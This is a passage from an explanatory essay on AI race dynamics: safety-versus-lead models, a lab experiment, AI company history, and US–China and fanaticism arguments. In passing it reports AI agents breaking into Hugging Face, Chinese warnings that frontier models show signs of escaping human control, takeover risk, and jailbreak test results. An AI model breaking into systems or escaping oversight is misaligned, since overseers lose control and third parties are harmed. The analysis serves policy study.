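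With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25. To win, the runner-up would need a safety level just under 0.05, which would make winning worth about 0.05 to it. Accepting defeat is worth the same amount (0.25 × 0.2). A gap of 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.5, so doubling the lead cuts the chance of disaster from 75 to 50 percent. If enmity is only 0.2, the leader can choose full safety at either gap. Making rivals less hostile can therefore reduce the risk more than widening the lead.

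Armstrong and colleagues also average over all possible gaps in capability between teams. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 0.8, their formulas give a 79 percent chance of disaster with two teams, 84 percent with three and 90 percent with five. Information increases the danger in this model. With two teams, the chance would fall to 69 percent if neither knew anyone's capability, including its own, because neither would find out that a rival was close behind.

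### Leaders that hate losing

At a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader knowingly accepts a 75 percent chance of disaster. It has an excuse, because if it raised its safety level to 0.3, the runner-up would undercut it and win with a level just under 0.1, making disaster more likely. AI companies use a version of this argument when they say that pausing alone would hand the lead to someone less careful.

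The excuse works for a little extra caution but not for a lot. If there are only two teams and the runner-up sees the leader commit to full safety, the runner-up can win with a safety level of just under 0.8. The chance of disaster then falls from 75 percent to about 20 percent, because the runner-up no longer has to give up as much safety to win.

Whether the leader would stand aside depends on its own enmity. With an enmity of 0.8, it values a rival's success at 0.2, so standing aside is worth 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. It expects 0.25 from racing, so it races. If its enmity were 0.5 and the runner-up's were still 0.8, standing aside would be worth 0.4 and the leader would do it. A leader with an enmity above 1 prefers disaster to a rival's victory, so it would not stand aside however safe the rival was.

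Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmity above 1, and their teams all choose simultaneously, so no team can visibly withdraw before its rivals decide. Real companies can, and the roadmap for Plan C includes this as a serious possibility. The results of withdrawing are less encouraging with three teams, because the remaining two still have to race each other.

### Leaders that misjudge the risk

The formula also relies on the leader knowing how dangerous its AI is. In the model, the only drawback of precautions is that they slow the leader down. A leader that is sure to win therefore takes every precaution its lead allows, even to remove a risk that it believes is tiny. Real precautions also cost money, take up staff and sacrifice months of sales. A company stops adding them when it thinks the next one would remove too little danger to justify the expense, so it stops too early if it underestimates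 the danger.

Suppose the leader stops at a safety level of 0.3 because it thinks that is enough. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, it still chooses 0.25, because the race prevents it from going higher. With a gap of 0.4, it could choose 0.5 but stops at 0.3. Doubling the lead therefore cuts the chance of disaster from 75 to 70 percent, instead of to 50, and widening the lead further would not reduce it any more. If the leader thinks 0.1 is enough, the size of the lead makes no difference to safety.

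A leader can misjudge its rivals too. *Information Hazards in AI Races* points out that an actor that overestimates a rival's capability may invest too much in its own, which raises the risk. A leader that is 0.4 ahead but believes it is only 0.2 ahead will choose a safety level of 0.25 when its actual lead allows 0.5. It wastes half of its lead because it has poor information about its rival, even if it understands the technology perfectly.

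A reckless company can also do damage from second place. If the runner-up sees no danger, it will drop every precaution to win, however little it minds losing. To stay ahead, a careful leader must then keep its safety level no higher than the gap between them. At an enmity of 0.2 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level falls from 1 to 0.2. The table lists these results.

| Situation | Leader's safety, gap 0.2 | Leader's safety, gap 0.4 |
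|---|---|---|
| Both see the risk, enmity 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Both see the risk, enmity 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Leader thinks 0.3 is enough, enmity 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Leader thinks 0.1 is enough, enmity 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Runner-up sees no risk, either enmity | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The rows with a mistaken leader or runner-up extend the model and use made-up numbers. No one has measured where a real company would stop. But a wider lead helps only if competition, rather than the company's own judgement, is limiting its safety, so a planner who wants to widen a company's lead needs some idea of which it is.

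### Racing first and pausing later

Armstrong and colleagues give each team a single choice, but AI companies can speed up or slow down as they learn more. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment, choosing any speed from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and in society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. When the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

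The firms can settle into a pattern in which the leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then waits for either safety or the follower to catch up. The follower keeps going at full speed in the meantime. Eventually both firms advance at the same pace as safety. The leader chooses the distance to maximise its own profits, even though the pause can look like a responsible company using its lead for safety. It may go well into dangerous territory before it pauses, and it never pauses if safety is too far behind.

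The pattern holds only if the firms face enough danger. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's capability lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of full speed. The result depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as costly as the real, changing rate does. Below 0.5, the firms can't keep pace with safety permanently, because either would gain by racing. Above 1, constant racing by both firms is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and keeping pace with safety are sustainable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

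The example uses an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader starts level with the safety threshold and a little ahead of its rival. If it slows down, lets the rival catch up, and then finds that the rival won't slow down, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but a profit-maximising leader that expects no restraint in return will still race, even though both firms would earn more by pacing together.

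Perpetual racing can also be the only possible outcome. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for two firms that start at the threshold, if the danger is low and the firms care little enough about distant profits. The proof allows for strategies that punish or reward past behaviour, so promises to reciprocate wouldn't end the race.

A company that underestimates a high danger can cause the same race. If one firm in the example believed the effective hazard was 0.45, half its real value, it would conclude that racing was better than permanent pacing whatever its rival did. The rival could not keep both firms at a safe pace, even if it understood the danger perfectly. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, but they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the losses to society. Indifference to those losses therefore also makes racing more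 likely.

Secrecy makes matters worse. If a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed period before release, the firm can race during that time while its rival paces, and gain a lasting advantage before the rival notices. When the danger is moderate, firms will keep pacing only if the delay before release is short enough. Outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the period of secrecy by reporting what each company has built but not released.

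This differs from the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information raises the danger because of what the firms can do with the information. A team that makes one irreversible choice can respond to news of a close rival only by cutting its precautions, while a firm that chooses repeatedly can also pause when its rival pauses or sprint when its rival sprints. AI companies can choose repeatedly for now, but a very fast takeoff would leave them little time to respond. It could also let a small lead decide the race, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that such races are usually more dangerous.

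### The runner-up's reaction

Widening one company's lead puts a rival further behind, and that rival may respond by taking more risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe examine this in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The states decide whether to deploy a dangerous technology before they have learned how to make it safe.

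If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up, so a race between equals is more dangerous. But if the states are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly close to the leader's level, it cuts corners to gamble on victory, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

In the GovAI model, the effect of a lead on safety is therefore more complicated than dividing the gap by enmity would suggest. A modest lead over a bitter rival can be more dangerous than no lead, because the rival can still win, but only by gambling. A lead so large that the rival sees no point in gambling would be safer. An adviser who recommends widening a lead should ask how far it will widen and how much the runner-up would hate to lose. The model concerns governments, but a company that expects to be driven out of business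 might reason in a similar way.

The GovAI researchers also find that safety research can partly defeat its own purpose, because making the riskiest version of a technology somewhat safer may tempt states that were holding back to use it. A leader that shares its safety methods with rivals could have this effect, although the methods would still reduce the danger if the rivals were going to deploy anyway.

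*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants recruited online were put in pairs, and each played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also earned more in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. When the players chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

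A game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, and a player's actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

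Participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, although the researchers had predicted safer play at 90. A group added later, with a maximum of 10 percent, chose it 64 percent of the time. A separate test of participants' appetite for risk didn't predict their choices.

The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis done after those predictions had failed. Participants who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but the evidence is fragile. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each additional step behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis controlled for the player's first-round choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it did not. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect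 was in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

The opponent's last move was a much more consistent predictor. For a participant who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that this is an association and doesn't isolate the effect of one move on the next. It still gives some reason to worry about how a reckless leader influences the companies trailing it.

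The experiment is weaker evidence about recklessness itself, because players who chose Unsafe risked only their own winnings and could not cause a disaster for anyone else. People might be more careful if others could be hurt, or less careful if others suffered most of the harm. The sums were also small, and the players were individuals with two minutes for each decision, whereas a company has lawyers, a board and a safety team. These results alone are a poor basis for a decision about a real lead.

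### How distrust creates rivals

Distrust of a leader can draw new competitors into the race as well as make existing ones more hostile. OpenAI was founded partly out of distrust of Google, which had bought DeepMind, then the most prominent AI laboratory, in 2014. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Altman, Musk and their colleagues announced OpenAI that December as a nonprofit that would work for the benefit of humanity.

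The same worry soon divided the founders. In September 2017, while they were discussing a new structure for OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever objected that it could give Musk absolute control over the resulting AI. They reminded him that all of them feared a dictatorship under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and argued that it would be a mistake to create a structure that could let Musk become a dictator instead. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

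Anthropic also came out of a split at OpenAI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left around the end of 2020 and started the company in 2021. Amodei has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. The founders wanted to put more weight on safety, but their company also became another leading competitor in the AI race.

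The emails about Google and about Musk's control became public through Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. A jury rejected the $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Regardless of the verdict, the emails are good evidence of what the founders said to one another at the time. They are weaker evidence of motive, because Altman was trying to win the support of a wealthy backer who already feared Google, and it can be hard to tell ambition from concern about who else might win.

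In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 79 to 84 percent under the assumptions used earlier, because the leader's nearest rival is likely to be closer behind. But the model treats every team as equally careful, and a new company might do enough safety research, or set a good enough example, to outweigh the extra competition. Google would probably have faced serious competitors even without OpenAI, so OpenAI's founders are at most partly responsible for the race or for restraining it.

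Distrust can also stop companies from pausing when all of them would like to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) opens with this exchange and then models two firms that would each stop if the other did. Neither firm can rule out that its rival is an irrational type that never stops, and each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped.

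If trust is low enough, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster, even if both firms are perfectly rational. At intermediate levels of trust, they might stop immediately or race to the end. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can destroy an equilibrium in which both firms would have stopped immediately, because at intermediate trust each may be tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Detection then has to become even faster before stopping is stable again.

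A company's reputation for recklessness harms others as well as itself. A careful rival that believes the leader will never stop has little reason to stop either. Even if that belief is wrong, the rival's decision to keep racing gives the leader reason to believe the same about the rival.

One way to reduce the hostility is to make losing less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the Armstrong model under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and rivals consider the donations only 20 percent as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.8 then has the same effect as one of about 0.44, and with a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Doubling the lead would raise it only slightly more. But rivals have to believe the winner will pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge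 that a company with profits that large might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

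## When the leader is an authoritarian state

An authoritarian state could take every precaution against losing control of its AI, then use the obedient AI to rule without its citizens' cooperation. Race models represent this danger only as enmity. But people have several reasons for wanting to keep such a state from leading, and these reasons don't all justify taking the same risks.

### The case for keeping such a state behind

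Repression takes a lot of people: soldiers to fire on crowds, police to make arrests and officials to keep the files. A ruler can fall when enough of them refuse. In December 1989, the Romanian army turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu, who lost power the same day. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that AI could remove this limit on autocrats by doing the enforcers' work.

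Amodei worries most about four tools. Swarms of armed drones could defeat armies abroad and follow every citizen at home. A government could use AI to read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who never said so openly. An AI companion could reshape the opinions of someone who had used it for years. AI could also plan a ruler's strategy, including how best to use the other tools. A government with all of these would need few human helpers, and those few would find it hard to organise a refusal.

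Each generation of AI helps to design the next, so the first country to automate that work may also keep extending its lead. Amodei makes this point in reply to people who expect countermeasures to appear. Drones can fight drones, and better cyberdefence can stop better hacking, but only if the defender's AI is about as good as the attacker's.

Nuclear weapons might still deter a conqueror, but Amodei isn't confident that they would. Powerful AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also subdue a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, so that there was no single moment when a nuclear response was clearly warranted. He accepts that perhaps none of this is feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

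The argument assumes only that the state's rulers want to stay in power and have AI that obeys them. It applies even if the state isn't reckless or especially aggressive.

Amodei ranks four kinds of actor by how much they worry him. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China is second only to the US in AI and already has an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with competitive AI come second. They normally have safeguards against using their armies and intelligence services against their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a small group might bypass those safeguards. Other non-democratic countries with large data centres come third, since they could seize the machines but can't build leading models. AI companies come last. They have the expertise, the computers and daily contact with millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy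 and infrastructure. Amodei, who heads an AI company, admits that ranking them is awkward for him.

The ranking is based on both each actor's capabilities and its past conduct. If it were based only on access to the best AI, American companies and the American government would come first. A planner who worries about a leader seizing power therefore has to watch the actors now in front as well as the one Amodei fears most. The ranking covers only the use of AI to take or keep power, so it doesn't show which actor is most likely to lose control of AI.

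### Anthropic's plan for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, proposes a plan based on this case. It describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armies.

In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. China can't match the models that American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to write the rules for AI and secure their computers against hacking, and most of the world economy runs on American AI. In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts its slightly weaker AI to use faster in industry, the army and hacking, and sells cheap systems to much of the developing world.

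When the paper appeared, Anthropic estimated the American lead at several months or more, so its plan requires the lead to grow. The plan relies on computing power. According to an analysis Anthropic cites, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

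Anthropic recommends three measures. The first is to tighten export controls. Smugglers bring restricted chips into China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models on such chips in South-East Asia, because American law at the time restricted the sale of the chips but not their remote use. The second is to punish distillation attacks, in which a company uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of another company's model and trains its own model on them. The third is to promote American AI abroad, which would leave Chinese suppliers with fewer customers.

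It is unclear whether the lead can grow this much. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou Li 周力, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the state of AI, describes a gap that keeps narrowing. Kimi K3, released in July by the Beijing company Moonshot, came fourth among 189 models in an assessment by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Fourth place would be unlikely if the American lead were a year or more, though one ranking can't establish how many months separate the two countries.

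Anthropic also argues that a wide lead would make AI safer, because companies in a close race skip precautions and governments hesitate to regulate them. But the nearest rival of a leading American company is usually another American company, a few months behind. A two-year national lead gives the leading company no extra time for safety work unless something stops its American rivals from overtaking it, and none of the three measures does that. Amodei addressed part of this problem in September by calling for slower progress in capabilities, while still warning against leaving AI to authoritarian powers.

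### Three arguments against racing

A person can think very badly of the Chinese government and still oppose racing against it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing harms even the likely winner. By racing, they mean putting speed first in order to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that at least equals the best humans at every cognitive task. They begin with the payoffs an advocate of racing might assume, then revise them step by step. The table shows the initial payoffs and the first two revisions.

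| Outcome for one country | Advocate's view | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting that the winner could dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The advocate sees a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. The first revision makes a mutual race worse, because haste increases several risks, including AI takeover, misuse and preventive war. Making AI obedient would remove only the risk of takeover. The second revision makes it less attractive to race while the other country holds back, because domination might require AI many generations ahead of the rival's, and the rival could steal the model or sabotage the project before then.

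Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Yet with the payoffs in the last column, a country that races still never does worse than one that holds back. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 either way. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but this ranking alone doesn't favour restraint. Their argument depends on the premises that no rival is certain to race and that a rival is less likely to race if the other country holds back.

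The same payoffs show how large this effect has to be. Suppose the rival has a 60 percent chance of racing if the country races. Racing is then worth 1.8 on average (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1). Holding back is worth more only if it lowers the rival's chance of racing below 40 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect cooperation to bring further benefits, which would make restraint easier to justify. But someone who is sure Beijing will race regardless can accept every danger they list and still want to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do in that case.

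*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions that advocates of racing already hold: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and put their own survival first. If both are true, a rival that sees an American project nearing success has good reason to attack it. Rivals might not attack if they didn't understand what was coming, but then the US would have no reason to race. The US could try to keep the project secret, but that is implausible for data centres of the size required. Rivals might also hold off because they thought they could still win, but a race that close would leave no time for safety. On this reasoning, China would have most reason to attack if the US had the secure lead of one to two years that Anthropic wants.

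Winning would also be dangerous. An AI that could defeat a superpower's army would threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could end the democracy the project was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman therefore see a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. Even very imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence.

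The argument depends on winning being bad for the winner. An official who expects a victorious US to keep control of its AI and remain a democracy would value racing alone at much more than 2. At 9, the trust required rises from 11 to 50 percent, and above 10 the situation is a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence despite the danger. The US sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. If the US considers both outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. Better evidence that China would hold back could reverse that decision.

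The third argument depends on a claim about what China is doing now. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that the US could be overtaken, provoke a war or lose control of AI. They believe China is not yet racing to superintelligence but that American behaviour could provoke it to start. They point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that Beijing doesn't talk in public as if it were trying to win one. Much of the lobbying that describes a race comes from American technology companies, which have an interest in the policies it supports.

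Anthropic sees China as a highly motivated rival and cites the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips. That could be accurate even if Beijing isn't trying to be first to superintelligence, since it may only want a strong AI industry. Chinese companies may be moving faster than their government. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and judges that Chinese companies are starting to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. If they come to take superintelligence seriously too, China might start racing no matter how restrained the US had been.

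Rendall and colleagues also respond to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the US should stay well ahead so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety. They object that this assumes China would not attack first and that the US government would want to use the lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned.

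Supporters of export controls can reply that the case against racing is mostly about haste, and that controls slow the rival without speeding up the leader. The US could restrict China's chips and slow its own companies at the same time, which is close to what Amodei now favours. This reply addresses concerns about loss of control fairly well, but it is weaker on provocation, because controls give China more reason to race even though they reduce its means of doing so. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants.

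### The same argument in Beijing

Chinese writers make a similar case against American leadership. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, asks who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. The article appeared in July on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Zhong argues that the US lets the market lead and pays too little attention to safety, and cites the break-in as an example of the consequences. Zhong also says that Washington regards AI as a tool of national security, and mentions foreign media reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran.

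Zhong's charge is carelessness, while Amodei's concerns aims and the lack of checks. Both could be right, in which case neither country would be a safe leader.

An official in Beijing could also make the case from American sources. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wants democracies to be able to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Katzke and Futerman point out that in an earlier essay he called for "robust military superiority" leading to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

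American elections and courts can restrain how a president treats Americans, but Chinese citizens can't vote in those elections, so these checks don't settle whether Beijing can trust the United States to lead in AI. Accountability at home is a good reason for Americans to prefer that their country lead, but a much weaker reason for anyone else.

In a *Qiushi* essay published on 16 November 2026, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing writes that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that humans don't expect and might even threaten human survival, and argues that no single country could contain such risks. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy cited by jacquesthibs, calls this the strongest language on existential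 risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

Qing also complains about the conduct of certain unnamed countries, evidently the US above all, and writes that repeated rounds of unilateral export controls have lowered trust between the great powers and delayed cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Anthropic expects the controls to have the opposite effect, arguing that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the US is far ahead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how an early concern with anyone's misuse of advanced AI turned into a focus on China, which makes the controls harder to present as a neutral safety measure.

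An essay is easy to publish, so it is weak evidence of what China would do. Qing doesn't call for slower development, and suggests that countries begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. According to jacquesthibs, some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. But the journal's website repeated the warning eleven days later, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had also reported in September that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the risks that worry Anthropic's researchers.

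Chinese companies' practices are less reassuring. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In American government tests that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

Each side's distrust can push the other to develop AI faster. Washington restricts chips because it fears a Chinese lead. Beijing then has reason to treat the restrictions as hostile and to invest more in its own chips and models. Washington can cite that investment as proof that it was right to hurry. A credible agreement could interrupt this cycle. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's record of the meeting adds little detail.

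### Bad government, domination and permanence

Arguments for keeping China behind often conflate the claims that it would use advanced AI to govern its own people badly, that it would dominate other countries, and that its rule would be permanent. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a wider American lead would not reduce all three risks equally.

The evidence for bad government at home is the strongest, because it concerns things the Chinese government already does. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications to control ethnic minorities. Qing's essay does little to allay this concern. Qing discusses deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons, but not a government's surveillance of its own citizens, and calls for respecting each state's right to choose how it governs AI.

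But a government doesn't need the world's best AI to monitor citizens who have no AI of their own. Amodei accepts this when he warns that the world could split into several autocratic spheres, each able to repress its own population even if none could conquer the others. In Anthropic's good scenario, China still gets AI as capable as the best of 2028 by 2029 or 2030, so the American lead postpones automated repression by a year or two. Chip controls might do more, since monitoring a billion people takes a lot of computing power however good the model is.

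Being authoritarian is an internal characteristic and doesn't make a country a threat to others, as the essay *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues. Evidence that China would dominate other countries therefore has to come from its conduct abroad. Anthropic has some relevant evidence. It describes Chinese hacking of foreign companies and governments, sales of surveillance technology to other autocrats, and military use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This shows that China is willing to intrude on other countries and is preparing to use AI in war, as other great powers also spy and arm themselves, but it doesn't show that China would try to rule other countries.

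Domination also takes ability, and the evidence on that is divided. Research on earlier general-purpose technologies, cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, suggests that a country is unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If these arguments are wrong and a decisive advantage is possible, a wider American lead would help more against Chinese domination than against repression inside China, because domination depends on being ahead. That lead would also put the US in a position to dominate everyone else.

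The claim that an AI-supported autocracy would be permanent has the least direct evidence. Amodei describes a plausible mechanism but has no cases to cite, because no government has yet replaced its enforcers with AI. Refusal by soldiers and police is also only one way that autocracies end or change. Rulers die, and their successors sometimes reverse their policies. An AI that obeys whoever is in office wouldn't stop a successor from doing so. A ruler could order the AI to preserve the system for ever, but it would then have to reliably follow those orders over the objections of later rulers for generations.

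Permanent rule also requires the AI to remain under human control. If it escapes, as Qing fears it might, the Communist Party loses power along with everyone else. So the harder people think alignment is, the less they should worry about eternal dictatorship and the more they should worry about a race.

Permanence deserves its own estimate because people use it to justify the largest risks. Suppose a planner thinks that a Chinese lead would have a 30 percent chance of resulting in world domination, and that such domination would have a 20 percent chance of being permanent. A Chinese lead then carries a 6 percent chance of permanent world dictatorship. If racing would cut the chance of a Chinese lead from 50 to 20 percent, it would reduce the chance of permanent dictatorship by 1.8 percentage points. These figures are invented, and they leave out temporary domination and repression within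 China, which also matter. But a planner who accepted them, and who considered permanent dictatorship as bad as losing control of AI, could not use permanence to justify a race that made loss of control 5 percentage points more likely.

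## When the leader is an ideological faction

An ideological faction seeks power for the sake of a doctrine. It might run a company, a ministry or a whole state, or be the few people inside one of these who instruct the leading AI. A reckless company doesn't want a disaster and an ordinary dictatorship wants to survive, so outsiders can influence both with threats and rewards. But a faction may accept ruin, including its own, if its doctrine calls for it.

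Few ideological factions are close to the lead in AI. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on what such groups might do with advanced technology, lists only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. They have about 2 percent of the world's people and 0.5 percent of its economic output, and according to the essay they have almost no chance of catching up. Dogma also slows research. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics".

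A faction is more likely to capture or steal a leading project than to build one. Most fanatical movements that won power did so through a coup or revolution, and such movements can grow quickly. The Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded. Strategists who track only which company or country is ahead could miss such a capture, because the leader's name might not change.

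### What counts as fanaticism

The essay defines ideological fanaticism by three traits. Fanatics are certain that they have found an infallible authority, such as a holy book, a party or a leader, and they treat doubt as wicked. They divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". They are ready to use any means, including extreme violence. Each trait varies in degree, and the danger is greatest when all three are strong. A Nazi who wasn't certain might change his mind, and a hateful person who refused to use violence would do much less harm.

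Strong conviction alone does not meet the definition. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he was open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and rejected violence. An unusual belief is not enough either, because the definition does not depend on how many people share it.

Fanaticism also differs from malevolence. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that malevolent people, those who are unusually narcissistic, manipulative, callous or sadistic, often reach power, as Hitler, Stalin and Mao did. Unlike malevolent people, who are usually self-interested, many fanatics will die for their cause. The leaders of fanatical movements have almost always been both fanatical and malevolent, but many of their followers were ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty.

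A company that screened its staff for malevolent traits might catch a sadist and still promote a kind, self-sacrificing believer in a murderous doctrine. The two types also respond differently to pressure. A selfish dictator might accept a comfortable exile that a true believer would refuse.

### The worst atrocities since 1800

The essay's historical evidence comes from a list of mass killings. The list leaves out accidental famines and epidemics, on the view that deliberate killing reveals most about what a group wants. It includes 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, with 266 million deaths in total. The ten worst account for 181 million, or 68 percent.

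The authors judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of those ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. They attribute the other two mainly to greed (Leopold II's rule in the Congo) and competition between states (the First World War). In their wider analysis of mass violence since 1800, fanatical actors caused 69 percent of deaths and non-fanatical actors 16 percent.

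The count of eight depends partly on how the authors divided the events. They split the Second World War into three entries and acknowledge that it could have been one. Merging them would leave six fanatical entries out of eight and make room for two more events, so the result could be anywhere from six to eight out of ten. The share of deaths depends less on such choices, but calculating it still requires judging which killers were fanatical. The authors say that they aren't historians and are unsure of many classifications. They claim only that fanaticism was among the few most important causes in each of the eight cases, along with others such as economic collapse and rivalry for power.

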